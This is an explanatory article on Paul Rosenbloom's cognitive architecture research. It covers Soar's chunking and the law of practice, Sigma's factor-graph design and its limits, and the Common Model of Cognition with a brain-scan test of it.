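# Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures and Paths to General Intelligence

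## What is a cognitive architecture, and what did Soar achieve?

Paul S. Rosenbloom is a computer and cognitive scientist, now professor emeritus at the University of Southern California (USC). With John Laird and Allen Newell, he developed Soar, one of the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Cognitive architectures are programs that aim to supply the fixed machinery of a whole mind. Rosenbloom later built a second architecture, Sigma, and helped draft the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus outline of humanlike minds. He also wrote *On Computing*, a book on the place of computing among the sciences. Since the 1980s he has argued that the way to general intelligence is to build whole minds from a few general mechanisms that combine to produce many abilities.

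Rosenbloom earned a degree in mathematical sciences at Stanford in 1976 and went to Carnegie Mellon University for graduate work. His adviser was Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science. Rosenbloom finished his doctorate in 1983, stayed on for a year, taught computer science and psychology at Stanford from 1984, and moved to USC in 1987. In the late 1990s he left architecture research for about a decade and looked for new research directions for USC's Information Sciences Institute. He returned to architecture research in the late 2000s with Sigma, and retired in 2022.

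### Fixed structure and the case for unified theories

*In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom's (2025) memoir of his research, defines a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures that combine with skills and knowledge to yield a mind. The term comes from computer design, where an architecture is roughly the set of instructions a computer can carry out. IBM's System/360 showed that machines with quite different hardware could share one such set. Just as a computer can run different programs on the same instruction set, a cognitive architecture can use different knowledge with the same memory systems, decision procedure and ways of learning. An agent that stacks blocks and one that flies a simulated helicopter should therefore differ only in what they know.

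Newell made the case for this approach in his William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987, which became the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Psychologists had many small theories, each fitted to its own family of experiments on memory, reaction time or problem solving. Newell argued that because a single mind produces all of that behavior, a single set of mechanisms should explain it. Such a theory is also harder to fudge, because a theorist who adjusts a mechanism to fit one experiment must keep that change when explaining all the others. Newell offered Soar as a candidate for such a theory.

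In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Rosenbloom said that studying abilities together helps researchers avoid "local optima". A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, although a quite different solution would be better. For example, a speech recognizer tuned to output one best guess for each word may score very well alone but still be the wrong part for a complete agent, which could have used its knowledge of the situation to choose among several guesses. Rosenbloom also expected researchers to find some scientific results only by looking at how abilities interact.

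Rosenbloom admits that an architecture gives up the best possible performance on each ability in return for breadth, so specialized systems can usually beat it at their own tasks. Whole minds are also hard to test. He recalls several workshops on how to evaluate architectures rigorously, none of which he thinks succeeded. He judges his own systems by whether they work, how much they cover, how simple they are and how much insight they give. Simplicity and insight are partly matters of taste, but an outsider can more easily judge the first two by looking at Soar's record.

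### The power law of practice

Soar's way of learning began as an explanation of a fact about people. Practice makes them faster, by a lot at first and then by less and less. Newell and Rosenbloom, in their 1981 chapter *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, collected practice curves from many tasks and compared the mathematical functions that might describe them. Rosenbloom wrote the software that found the best-fitting version of each candidate, including exponential curves, hyperbolic curves and power laws. They settled on the power law:

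T = A + B(N + E)^−α

Here T is the time the task takes on trial N, and A is the minimum time, which practice can't reduce. B sets the size of the part that practice can reduce, α sets how steeply that part falls, and E is the amount of practice people had before the experiment.

With A = 0, E = 0, B = 10 seconds and α = 0.4, the first trial takes 10 seconds, the tenth about 4.0 seconds and the hundredth about 1.6. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time to about 40 percent of its previous value. The nine trials after the first reduce the time by about 6 seconds, and the next ninety reduce it by only about 2.4. Prior practice flattens the measured curve. With E = 9, a person takes about 4.0 seconds on the first trial of the experiment and about 3.1 on the tenth.

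An exponential curve also flattens out, so it is easy to confuse with a power law. Under an exponential law, every trial removes the same fraction of the time still open to improvement, while under a power law that fraction falls with practice. In the example above, trial 2 takes 24 percent less time than trial 1, trial 11 takes a little under 4 percent less than trial 10, and trial 101 takes about 0.4 percent less than trial 100.

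Newell and Rosenbloom explained the falling fraction by chunking, an idea psychologists already used to describe how people combine several items in memory into one. They assumed that people acquire chunks at a steady rate, that each relevant chunk saves time, and that large chunks are useful less often than small ones. In one classic experiment, people saw ten lights, some of them on, and pressed the matching buttons. A particular state of two lights comes up about once in four trials, a particular state of five lights about once in 32, and a particular complete pattern once in 1,023. Learners soon have all the small chunks, and then they wait longer and longer for a chance to learn or use a bigger one. If all chunks came up equally often, the same steady learning would produce a curve closer to an exponential.

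Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) then showed that the power law could be an artifact of averaging. Researchers had usually plotted group averages, and an average of exponential curves need not be exponential. Suppose two people both start at 10 seconds, and one cuts the time by half on every trial while the other cuts it by 5 percent. Their average time falls by 27.5 percent on the first trial but by only about 5 percent on the eleventh, because by then the slow learner accounts for nearly all of the remaining time. The average shows falling proportional gains, as a power law does, even though each person's proportional gain is constant.

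The later reply, *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), points out that both the power law and the exponential make a strong assumption about how the speedup unfolds. It tests versions that allow a delay before the main gains arrive, using statistical methods that penalize a curve for being flexible enough to fit anything. A delayed exponential, not a power law, did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks.

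This weakens the 1981 explanation, because the assumption about rare large chunks was meant to turn an exponential curve into a power law, and individual learners' curves may be exponential after all. It matters much less for chunking as a way for a program to learn, because a program that stores the results of its own work will get faster with practice whatever the exact shape of the curve.

Rosenbloom recalls that compiling a sequence of steps into one new rule was the easy part. It was harder to make the program create the right rules at the right moments, in any task, without a programmer's help. He spent at least a year on this problem with essentially no progress, and in the meantime wrote a championship-level program for the board game Othello. The solution was to tie learning to impasses. When the program's knowledge wasn't enough to decide what to do, it would work out an answer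 and store the result.

His thesis program also used this mechanism to model a second effect. People respond faster when the layout of controls matches what they do, as when the upper of two elevator buttons is the one for going up. Because Rosenbloom's model covered both practice and this layout effect, it could model how the two interact without further work, which is a small example of what Newell wanted from a unified theory.

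### How Soar decides and learns

Laird, a fellow student, had meanwhile built a general problem solver with Newell. It also used production rules (if-then units of knowledge) and also responded to impasses, in its case by setting up subgoals. The first joint paper on Soar with chunking appeared in 1984. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how the current version works, whose core still follows the early design.

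A robot in a corridor, for example, might have to reach its charger, with one door on the left and another on the right. Its working memory, the short-term store for its current situation and goals, holds the goal, the robot's position and a rough map.

All rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. Some propose operators, Soar's term for physical or mental actions. Here one rule fires twice and proposes both "go left" and "go right". Other rules may add preferences: one proposal is better than another, two are equally good, one is the best possible, or the robot should reject one. Soar's rules are more like advice, and many can influence one choice, whereas older rule-based programs picked one rule to run and that rule was itself the action.

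When no more rules can fire, a fixed decision procedure compares the preferences. If a rule had marked "left" as better than "right", the robot would go left and the cycle would start again. Here no rule has marked either door as better, so the procedure cannot choose and the result is a tie impasse.

Soar now creates a subgoal to decide between left and right. The subgoal has its own workspace but can read everything in the original situation, and the same cycle of proposals, preferences and decisions runs inside it. The robot can use that cycle to look ahead. It simulates going left and finds the charger in the next room on its map, then simulates going right and finds a dead end. It then adds a new preference to the original situation, "left is better than right". That breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the subgoal and its scratch work.

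Chunking happens as soon as the new preference appears. Soar traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal to find which facts in the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the example, the new rule is roughly that if the goal is to reach an object, and one proposed door leads to the room that holds it and another to a dead end, Soar prefers the first door. The color of the floor is not a condition because the result didn't depend on it. The next time the robot faces such a choice, in this corridor or another, the rule fires at once and no impasse arises.

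Besides ties, Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, or when it has chosen an operator but has no rules to carry it out. For example, a robot that selects "fetch the cup" may have to work out in a subgoal that this means finding the cup, going to it and picking it up. Chunking then learns rules that propose or perform actions, by the same procedure that learned the preference for the left door.

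The design gives Soar three nested loops that run at different speeds. Rules respond immediately, each decision takes several waves of rules, and each subgoal takes many decisions. Chunking moves knowledge from the slower loops to the fastest one. Rosenbloom told MIRI that these loops were the largest piece of Soar's design he carried over into Sigma.

### What Soar could do

Soar's early results mattered to its builders because they came from few parts: one kind of long-term memory (rules), one way to decide, one way to learn and one response to being stuck. Different search methods, which AI textbooks list as separate algorithms, arose in Soar from differences in what the agent knew about its task. Soar also produced plans without a planning module, because when it looked ahead in a subgoal, it learned rules that together served as a plan.

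Soar's first test on an industrial-size task was R1-Soar, which Rosenbloom, Laird, John McDermott, Newell and Edmund Orciuch described in 1985. McDermott's R1 was an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules of thumb, and it configured the parts of a computer order. R1-Soar took on part of the same task, starting with a basic description of the problem, which it could solve slowly by search. Extra rules then added expertise that reduced the search. Programmers could write those rules by hand, as they had for R1, or Soar could produce them by chunking its own solutions. Unlike the expert systems of that period, R1-Soar could fall back on its basic description of the problem when its rules ran out.

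Still, R1-Soar only got faster at something it could already do. If a chunk only stores the result of reasoning the agent can already do, it is not obvious how Soar could learn anything new. Suppose someone tells a Soar agent that Ann's office is room 12. If the agent just copies the statement in a subgoal, the trace leads back to the statement, and the resulting rule amounts to "if you hear that Ann's office is room 12, then Ann's office is room 12". This rule won't help the agent recall the room the next day, because it applies only when someone repeats the statement.

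Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell got around this in 1987 with a method they called data chunking. In a subgoal, the agent rebuilds the fact from pieces it already has, such as the names and room numbers it knows, and uses what it heard only to steer the search toward the right combination. Chunking leaves out knowledge that only steered a search, so the new rule has the question as its only condition and supplies "room 12" as the answer. Soar could now memorize facts without any new mechanism, which Rosenbloom counts among the project's most unexpected results.

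Scott Huffman and Laird stated the general principle in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995). Chunking only summarizes reasoning, but when the reasoning in a subgoal includes a guess that goes beyond the evidence, the chunk contains a generalization that the agent did not have before. I think most readers would accept this answer to the objection, as long as one adds that chunking turns a bad guess into a rule as easily as a good one.

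The largest systems came in the 1990s, when the US military funded simulated pilots for its training exercises. Laird's group at the University of Michigan modeled the crews of fixed-wing aircraft, and Rosenbloom's group at USC modeled helicopter pilots and their commanders. A separate copy of Soar controlled each pilot. TacAir-Soar, the fixed-wing system, has more than 8,000 rules, and Laird reports that it and its helicopter counterpart performed all US tactical air missions in simulation. The pilots flew without human control, changed their missions and chain of command as events required, and spoke to each other in standard military language. Rosenbloom's *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) lists one contract for this work, from 1995 to 1998, for about $5.2 million.

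The Soar pilots show that the architecture could run in real time with a great deal of knowledge. Rosenbloom writes that key observers had the impression that people were controlling the aircraft. But the measure of success was taking part in large demonstrations for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1997 and 1998, and no controlled comparison tested the pilots against a rival design. Their expertise was also limited to one field. A Soar pilot could not have configured a computer, although another program built on the same architecture did.

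### Where Soar ran into trouble

Learning could slow Soar down. To match a rule, Soar has to find items in working memory that satisfy all the conditions at once. If a rule has five conditions and ten items satisfy each one, there may be 100,000 combinations to check. A chunk can save a hundred steps of reasoning but take more computation than those steps every time Soar tries to match it. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom addressed this in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. They limited the ways an agent could represent things, so that a condition no longer had many candidates. This was less convenient, since an agent could no longer simply list all the objects in a room under one heading. In 2000, Rosenbloom was still publishing on how much computation learned rules require.

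Later engineering brought much of this under control. Laird reports that Soar's long-term memories have held millions of items while agents kept reacting in real time, and that chunking speeds agents up far more than it slows them down. The size of working memory remains a problem because matching takes significantly more computation as it grows. This is one reason Soar now keeps its store of facts outside working memory.

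Soar was less well established as a theory of human thought than as AI. Stanford's psychology department had not wanted to keep Rosenbloom, and he suggests this may have been because he ran no experiments on people and had only an abstract connection to models of human behavior. Researchers did most of the detailed modeling of human behavior in ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, attributes the differences between the two to their purposes, with ACT-R developed around modeling human behavior and Soar around building capable agents.

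By the late 1990s Rosenbloom could not find a way to extend Soar while keeping it simple. Newell had died in 1992, the military work had left Rosenbloom ambivalent about applications, and a sabbatical spent trying to model emotion in Soar produced only what he called "a bit of a model of frustration". He describes the period as a burnout. The technical difficulty came from his strict rule that an architecture should have at most one module for each major capability.

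Laird departed from this design and kept developing Soar. He added a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory that stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision. Both replaced data chunking, which was impractical because the agent had to stop what it was doing to memorize something, whereas a separate memory can work in the background. He also added mental imagery and reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward. The robot in the corridor could use reinforcement learning if it had no map. It would try both doors, and success would gradually raise the value of the better one. Chunking can't learn this way because it requires decisions that come out the same way every time.

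The additions made Soar more capable but not general. Laird rates the architecture on fifteen capabilities that a humanlike agent should have. He gives it a yes on eight, a partial on five, and a no on the other two, a sense of self and a base of common sense. The best Soar learner, an agent named Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in plain language, but it gets little further without close human guidance. Laird writes that after 40 years of work on Soar, it feels as though essential elements are still missing, above all an agent's ability to build itself up from a starting stock of knowledge.

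Rosenbloom agreed that the simple versions of Soar had not been enough. He told MIRI that they could not even fully account for thinking, and that they fell further short on perception, movement and emotion. But he drew the opposite conclusion to Laird's and decided to look for a small set of more general mechanisms, a search he began with Sigma.

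## How does Sigma try to do more with fewer mechanisms?

Rosenbloom began Sigma in 2008 at USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, which applies computing and storytelling to military training. The US Army funded the work for about a decade and let him choose its direction. The program had no name for its first few years because he wasn't sure whether he was building one architecture or a toolkit for building many.

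### From Soar's lessons to Sigma's aims

When MIRI asked Rosenbloom in 2013 what he had learned from Soar, he gave five lessons. Researchers should look for one architecture that covers many abilities. They should try to get a new ability from existing mechanisms before adding a new mechanism, a habit Newell called listening to the architecture. They need a program that runs fast enough for complex experiments, because they learn what is wrong with the design from those experiments. Soar's three nested control loops were worth keeping. Soar's few mechanisms were not general enough.

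Four aims for Sigma grew out of this. Grand unification means covering perception, movement and emotion as well as thought in one architecture. Functional elegance means getting many abilities from the interaction of a few general mechanisms, which Rosenbloom compared to finding "cognitive Newton's laws". Sufficient efficiency means running fast enough to be useful, at about 50 milliseconds per cognitive cycle, his estimate of the human pace. Generic cognition, an aim he took from Soar, means using the same architecture to model human thought and to build artificial minds. These aims are in tension, since a general mechanism usually runs more slowly than one built for a single job.

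Rosenbloom kept early Soar's plan of one long-term memory and one way of learning, but he replaced the rules and chunking with graphical models, which are more general. These models break a complicated function of many variables into a network of simpler ones. Researchers had already used them to reason with symbols, estimate probabilities and process signals such as speech. In *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System*, Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun (2017) call their guiding idea the graphical architecture hypothesis. It holds that the key to progress on the four aims is to combine what researchers have learned from decades of separate work on cognitive architectures and on graphical models.

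### Factor graphs and the sum-product algorithm

Sigma uses factor graphs, a very general kind of graphical model. Suppose a function of five variables is the product of three smaller functions, or factors:

f(u, w, x, y, z) = f1(u, w, x) · f2(x, y, z) · f3(z)

The factor graph has a node for each variable and each factor, and a line joins each factor to the variables it uses. Here f1 connects to u, w and x, f2 connects to x, y and z, and f3 connects only to z. If each variable can take ten values, a table of the whole function needs 100,000 entries, but separate tables for the three factors need only 2,010 in total.

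The split also saves work in answering questions. One common question is how much total weight the function gives to each value of x, whatever the other variables are. Mathematicians call this the marginal of x. Working it out directly means adding up 10,000 combinations of u, w, y and z for every value of x. The sum-product algorithm does the sums in separate parts of the graph instead:

g(x) = [sum over u and w of f1(u, w, x)] · [sum over y and z of f2(x, y, z) · f3(z)]

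Now each bracket has only 100 terms. The algorithm treats each bracket as a message to x, a list of ten numbers, one for each value of x. To build the second message, it starts with f3, multiplies by f2 and sums out y and z. At x it multiplies the two messages value by value. The answer is exact if the graph has no loops, but often only approximate if it does. Sigma stops when new messages barely differ from the old ones.

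A smaller example is a robot that doesn't know where it is. From past experience, it gives place A a probability of 0.6 and place B 0.4. Its camera then detects a door, which happens 20 percent of the time at A and 90 percent of the time at B. Multiplying the prior (0.6, 0.4) by the evidence (0.2, 0.9) gives (0.12, 0.36). Dividing each number by their sum, 0.48, gives (0.25, 0.75), so the robot is now three times as likely to be at B as at A.

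Rules fit the same format. Suppose the robot should go left from A and right from B. A programmer can write these rules as a table with 1 for the pairs "A, left" and "B, right" and 0 for the other two pairs. If the robot is certainly at A, its location is represented as (1, 0). Multiplying by the table and summing over places gives 1 for left and 0 for right, as an ordinary production rule would. If its location is represented as (0.25, 0.75), the same calculation gives 0.25 for left and 0.75 for right. So a rule is a factor whose values are all 0 or 1, and it still works when its condition is uncertain.

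Tables are enough for places and actions, but a sound wave or a position in space varies continuously. Sigma therefore stores every function in piecewise-linear form, dividing the range of the variables into box-shaped regions that each have their own linear function. Using many small regions, it can approximate a continuous curve as closely as a programmer wants. For a probability distribution over separate options, each option gets one region with a constant value. For symbols, the constants can only be 0 or 1, and each region gets a name.

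Rosenbloom (2012), in *Extending Mental Imagery in Sigma*, used this format to give Sigma a visual imagination without a separate module. In the Eight Puzzle, a game with eight sliding tiles, each tile has its own plane, with the value 1 where the tile lies and 0 elsewhere. Sigma slides a tile by moving the boundaries of its region, and in other pictures it finds where two objects overlap by multiplying their planes. It could also scale and reflect shapes, and rotate them, though only in steps of 90 degrees. The operations he added to move shapes also helped later with episodic memory and reinforcement learning, the kind of reuse he was hoping for.

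### Layers, loops and learning

Sigma has two layers. The lower layer, the graphical architecture, contains the factor graph and passes the messages. The upper layer, the cognitive architecture, has a working memory, a long-term memory and a decision procedure. Programmers write knowledge for the upper layer as conditionals, which Sigma compiles into the graph. In a conditional that acts as a rule, messages flow only from conditions to actions. In one that represents a probabilistic relation, they flow both ways, so seeing a door can change the robot's estimate of where it is, and knowing where it is can change how strongly it expects a door. Soar later needed separate memories for skills, facts and past episodes, but Sigma represents them as different patterns of conditionals in one memory.

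The three nested loops work much as they do in Soar. The fastest is a single cycle, in which Sigma takes in perceptions, passes messages until they settle, and then makes a decision and learns. The second is deliberate, step-by-step problem solving, which consists of a series of these cycles. The slowest is reflection, which begins at an impasse. Sigma's preferences are numeric from the start, whereas Soar began with symbolic ones.

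All learning in Sigma is a form of gradient descent, which improves a function through many small changes in the direction that reduces its error. The messages that reach a factor during ordinary inference already indicate which values the evidence favors. Sigma scales these messages by a learning rate and adds them to the function stored in the factor. If a factor gives A and B equal weight but the evidence keeps favoring B, its weight for B gradually rises. A neural network usually needs a separate backward pass to compute these changes. Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in 1995 that some graphical models don't need one, and Rosenbloom built on their result, although his version only approximates the true gradient.

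### Reinforcement learning without a module

Reinforcement learning was an early test of functional elegance. Soar and several other architectures had dedicated mechanisms for it, but in *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning in Sigma* (2012), Rosenbloom asked whether Sigma's existing mechanisms could produce it.

The task was a row of six squares, numbered 1 to 6, with the goal at square 4. The agent could move left or right and received a reward of 9 at the goal. It had to learn a value for each move from each square, even though most moves bring no immediate reward. Gradient descent can learn such values only if something supplies evidence about them, so Rosenbloom wrote a conditional that passes predicted rewards backward:

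value of a move = 0.95 × (reward at the next square + future reward expected from there)

The factor of 0.95 makes distant rewards count for less. Moving right from square 3 should be worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. From square 2 the same move should be worth 0.95 × 8.55, or about 8.12, and from square 1 about 7.72. The agent therefore has a reason to head for the goal even from several moves away.

After 20 trials from each end of the row, the agent preferred moving toward the goal. In this version, Rosenbloom gave the agent a model of what its moves would do. Sigma could not at first learn such a model, or learn the values without one, because both require comparing two successive situations and its working memory held only one at a time. Both kinds of learning worked once he let working memory briefly hold the current and next situations together during each decision.

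The paper won an award at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. It supports the narrow claim that reinforcement learning needs no module of its own, and Rosenbloom said it did not yet deal with larger problems or compare Sigma with other architectures. The count of mechanisms also depends on how one treats knowledge written by hand. A person wrote the conditional that passes rewards backward, which is much of what a reinforcement learning algorithm does. In *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Rosenbloom concedes that such knowledge must be either learnable or innate. If it is innate, he writes, there is only a fine distinction between calling it knowledge and calling it part of a module. Sigma's small number of mechanisms is less impressive the more programmers had to add to them.

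### Reasoning about another mind

Theory of mind is the ability to form beliefs about what others want and will do. In 2013, Rosenbloom, David Pynadath and colleagues extended Sigma to make separate decisions for several agents and tried it on standard two-player games. Its choices matched game theory's equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But each player knew the other's payoffs, which people rarely do.

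In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Theory of Mind in the Sigma Cognitive Architecture*, Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Marsella (2014) removed that assumption. Two agents, A and B, bargained over two apples and two oranges. A wanted as much fruit as possible. In one condition, B was cooperative and wanted A to have all of it. In the other, B was competitive and wanted the apples, but was happy to let A have the oranges. B followed a fixed strategy but departed from it at random 10 percent of the time.

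The researchers built four versions of A. One had no model of B. Another learned how often B made each move in each situation. A third started with both possible sets of goals and worked out which one B had. The last used inverse reinforcement learning to infer B's goals from its behavior. All four used the same gradient descent, although the last also needed a small extension to Sigma.

| How A models B | Milliseconds per cycle | A's reward, cooperative B | A's reward, competitive B |
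|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 306 | 7.11 | 5.88 |
| Frequency of B's moves | 309 | 7.13 | 5.88 |
| Two candidate sets of goals | 1,343 | 7.12 | 5.83 |
| Goals inferred from behavior | 560 | 7.17 | 5.85 |

The models of B were mostly right. After 1,000 cycles, the version with two candidate sets of goals gave the wrong set a probability below 0.1 percent, and the version that inferred B's goals had identified the outcomes B liked best. But they barely improved A's score. When the researchers switched B from cooperative to competitive or the reverse, the version with two candidate sets did better than the rest by at most 0.12 points. Pynadath and colleagues concluded that B's behavior was too simple to reveal differences between the methods, and they proposed letting B learn too.

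The timings are clearer. In a game with four pieces of fruit, even the fastest version took about six times Sigma's target of 50 milliseconds, and the slowest took about 27 times the target.

### Emotion, attention and neural networks

In 2015, Rosenbloom, Jonathan Gratch and Volkan Ustun returned to emotion, which Rosenbloom had tried and failed to model in Soar. They started with appraisal, the early stage of an emotion in which a mind assesses what a situation means for it. Psychologists describe appraisal with a small set of variables, and the team added two of them to Sigma. For desirability, Sigma compares the current situation with its goals and estimates how close they are. For surprise, it compares the contents of part of its long-term memory just before and just after learning. A big change means Sigma had poorly anticipated what happened.

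Surprise suits Sigma well because the architecture already learns on every cycle and only has to measure how much it learned. The team then used both appraisals to help direct attention toward surprising or desirable things. They called this a first step. Appraisal is only the beginning of an emotion, and a system can calculate surprise without feeling it.

A later appraisal, which measures how correct Sigma's results are, became central to adding neural networks. In 2016 and 2017 Rosenbloom, Ustun and Abram Demski, a doctoral student who had worked on Sigma's learning from early on, extended the architecture to run and train neural networks. Sigma treats a network's units as elements with activation levels and its links as relations with numerical weights. This let the team add feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops, by extending existing mechanisms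 instead of building a neural module.

### What didn't work

Rosenbloom never got chunking to work in Sigma. He told MIRI in 2013 that work on a general version was under way. In 2017 he still listed the learning of new procedures as missing, and he reports in his memoir that numerous attempts had failed, including one at a narrow version that would only have produced rules. This is a serious gap in the design because gradient descent adjusts the numbers in existing conditionals but doesn't write new ones. Sigma therefore lacks Soar's link from the slow loops to the fast one.

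Rosenbloom counts the lack of a large knowledge base among the project's biggest misses. He had long considered connecting Sigma to a major knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, but never tried. As a result, nobody knows how Sigma's memory would perform with a large amount of general knowledge. Speed was also a problem. In 2017, he reported that Sigma still could not complete a cycle in about 50 milliseconds on complex tasks.

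Sigma's most promising application was virtual humans, simulated people for training and games. The team rebuilt the mind of a character that the US Navy used to teach junior leaders to talk with their subordinates. It also built a shoplifter and a security guard for a simulated convenience store, which combined simple rules with map learning and reinforcement learning. Ustun later led the work on virtual humans toward other approaches, such as using multiagent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once, to teach characters basic individual and team behavior. The team hoped Sigma's richer abilities might still prove useful later.

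### Did Sigma test its hypothesis?

The demonstrations were too small to test the graphical architecture hypothesis. USC ICT's *Research* page, the project's own summary, lists the Eight Puzzle, part of Tetris, movement along a corridor and the recognition of isolated words from a small vocabulary. Sigma never had an application on the scale of the Soar pilots. The hypothesis also includes the claim that joining the two traditions is the key to progress, and testing that would require comparing Sigma with other designs on a large task.

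Sigma did well on its aim of broad coverage for such a small team, but it missed its target for speed. Whether it achieved simplicity is open to dispute because of the knowledge that people had to write by hand. The work does establish that one kind of graph and one learning mechanism, with modest extensions, can produce small working versions of abilities that other architectures handle with separate modules. It remains unknown whether those abilities would keep working together in an agent with a lot to know and do. Rosenbloom acknowledges that Sigma may not be the best way to build a mind, and that his taste for elegance could have misled him.

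Others have since tried to rebuild Sigma. *PySigma* (Zhou and Ustun, 2021) presents a new formulation in Python, which Rosenbloom describes as a version for continuous data that might eventually support a form of chunking. Himanshu Joshi, another member of the group, has worked on a faster, stripped-down version in C++. Rosenbloom put aside a planned study of personality when he became ill, and he writes that his own work on Sigma has probably ended. He still sees untapped potential in its design, whereas he regarded Soar as a dead end in the late 1990s, but he expects that others will have to develop it.

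## What do humanlike minds share, and where does their study fit among the sciences?

Soar and Sigma are two of many cognitive architectures. One survey that Rosenbloom cites mentions 195 and covers 84 in detail, 49 of which were still under active development. Programs this complex are hard to compare. While still building Sigma, Rosenbloom began working with others to identify what the humanlike architectures have in common.

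### From Standard Model to Common Model

In 2013 Rosenbloom organized a symposium on integrated cognition with Christian Lebiere, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who works on ACT-R. They had complained to each other that no conference accepted work from every part of the field. Lebiere closed the meeting with a talk proposing a "Standard Model of the Mind", named after the one in particle physics, and listed a few things he thought it should contain. The audience came from AI, cognitive science, robotics and neural modeling, and although many had architectures of their own, they surprised the organizers by agreeing with him.

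Laird, who was at the symposium, joined the effort, so its three leaders represented ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. They published *A Standard Model of the Mind* in 2017 and held another symposium that year to test it with the community. On their page *2017 Symposium*, the organizers told participants to expect gaps in the model. An omission often meant that researchers had not yet agreed about a topic, not that the topic was unimportant.

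Nearly everyone at the meeting accepted the model as a starting point, and the biggest disagreement was over its name. Some worried that calling it a "standard" would put pressure on researchers from above, as Noam Chomsky's Standard Theory had in linguistics. Hinrichs and Forbus, in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017), added that the comparison with physics was weak. Physics has symmetry laws that give its model predictive power, while the study of minds has no obvious equivalent and no agreed level of detail at which to list the parts. The organizers polled the community in several stages, and the 2018 symposium used the winning name, the Common Model of Cognition.

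### What the model contains

The model covers human minds and any artificial minds similar enough to describe in the same way. Other kinds of intelligence may work quite differently. The model's five main parts are working memory, procedural memory for skills, declarative memory for facts, perception, and action.

Suppose a teacher asks a child for seven times eight. Perception puts the question into working memory. Procedural memory, which holds something like rules, then selects an action, in this case a request to declarative memory. Declarative memory retrieves "56" and places it in its buffer, a reserved area of working memory. On the next cycle, procedural memory selects another action, saying the answer, and the motor module carries it out. Modules communicate only through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and action.

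Sixteen assumptions describe how these parts operate. The modules run in parallel, and each does many small computations at once, so the child can keep listening while searching for the answer. But procedural memory selects only one action per cycle. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people, which allows about 20 steps of thought per second.

The memories contain symbols with quantities attached. "Seven times eight is 56" is a symbolic fact, and attached numbers might record how recently the child used it. Those numbers influence which fact declarative memory returns. Learning happens automatically as a side effect of this activity. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird (2022) tell general readers in *Thinking About Thinking* that people don't decide what goes into long-term memory. The architecture learns from whatever they think about by storing facts, compiling steps into new skills and adjusting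 choices according to reward.

The Common Model contains only what researchers agree a humanlike mind needs, so nobody can run it as a program. The researchers don't claim that those parts are enough to make a humanlike mind.

### A test on brain scans

Andrea Stocco, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Washington, treated the model's diagram as a prediction about which brain regions influence each other. In a 2021 study, he and colleagues, including Laird and Lebiere, tested it on brain scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain data from healthy young adults. During the scans, participants did six tasks covering working memory, emotion recognition, decision-making, analogies, language and arithmetic, and social judgment.

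Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, explain the method and extend it. They match each of the five parts to a brain region. Working memory goes with the prefrontal cortex, for example, and procedural memory with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. An equation then describes how activity changes:

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions and x is the set of outside events, such as a picture appearing on a screen. C gives the effect of each event on each region, and A gives the effect of each region on the others. To represent an architecture, the researchers set A to zero wherever the architecture has no link between regions. Software then adjusts the other values to match the scans as closely as possible. The final score penalizes complexity, so an architecture can't get the best score just by having more links.

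The 2021 study compared the Common Model with six alternatives that linked the same five regions differently. Three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which everything passes through one region (the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe). The other three were hierarchies that run from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different stage in each. The Common Model fit the data far better than any of them.

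Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison on 168 people who lay in the scanner with no task, using slow artificial waves in place of outside events. The Common Model again fit best, with odds in its favor above 10^250 to 1 against every rival. The figure is so large partly because the calculation multiplies the evidence from every participant, and odds of about 31 to 1 per person are enough to reach it. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same architecture. When the researchers let the architecture vary between people, they found a 96.4 percent probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any rival.

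This kind of comparison can rank the candidates, but the best one may still be wrong. One rival, the prefrontal hub design, was also very close to the Common Model. Sibert and colleagues describe the Common Model as roughly that design plus a direct link between perception and action, so its win over this rival is mainly evidence for that link. The scans also can't show whether the mind uses symbols, picks one action every 50 milliseconds or learns as a side effect, because minds that differ on all three points could have the same wiring. The five regions also leave out much of the brain, and in the resting study "perception" covered only vision.

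Stocco's group has partly answered the worry that researchers chose the rival models by hand. In another study, they inferred the links between regions from the scans without starting from a candidate design, and the resulting network resembled the Common Model more than any of the alternatives. However, they still looked only at regions chosen to match the model's parts.

### Does a shared lineage explain the agreement?

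Agreement among three architectures is less impressive if their builders learned from the same people. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom all earned doctorates in computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Newell advised Laird and Rosenbloom, while John Anderson, the creator of ACT-R, advised Lebiere and sat on Rosenbloom's dissertation committee. Sigma is in many ways a descendant of Soar. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, a paper at the 2017 symposium, Bello and Bringsjord questioned whether the evidence for convergence met a high enough standard.

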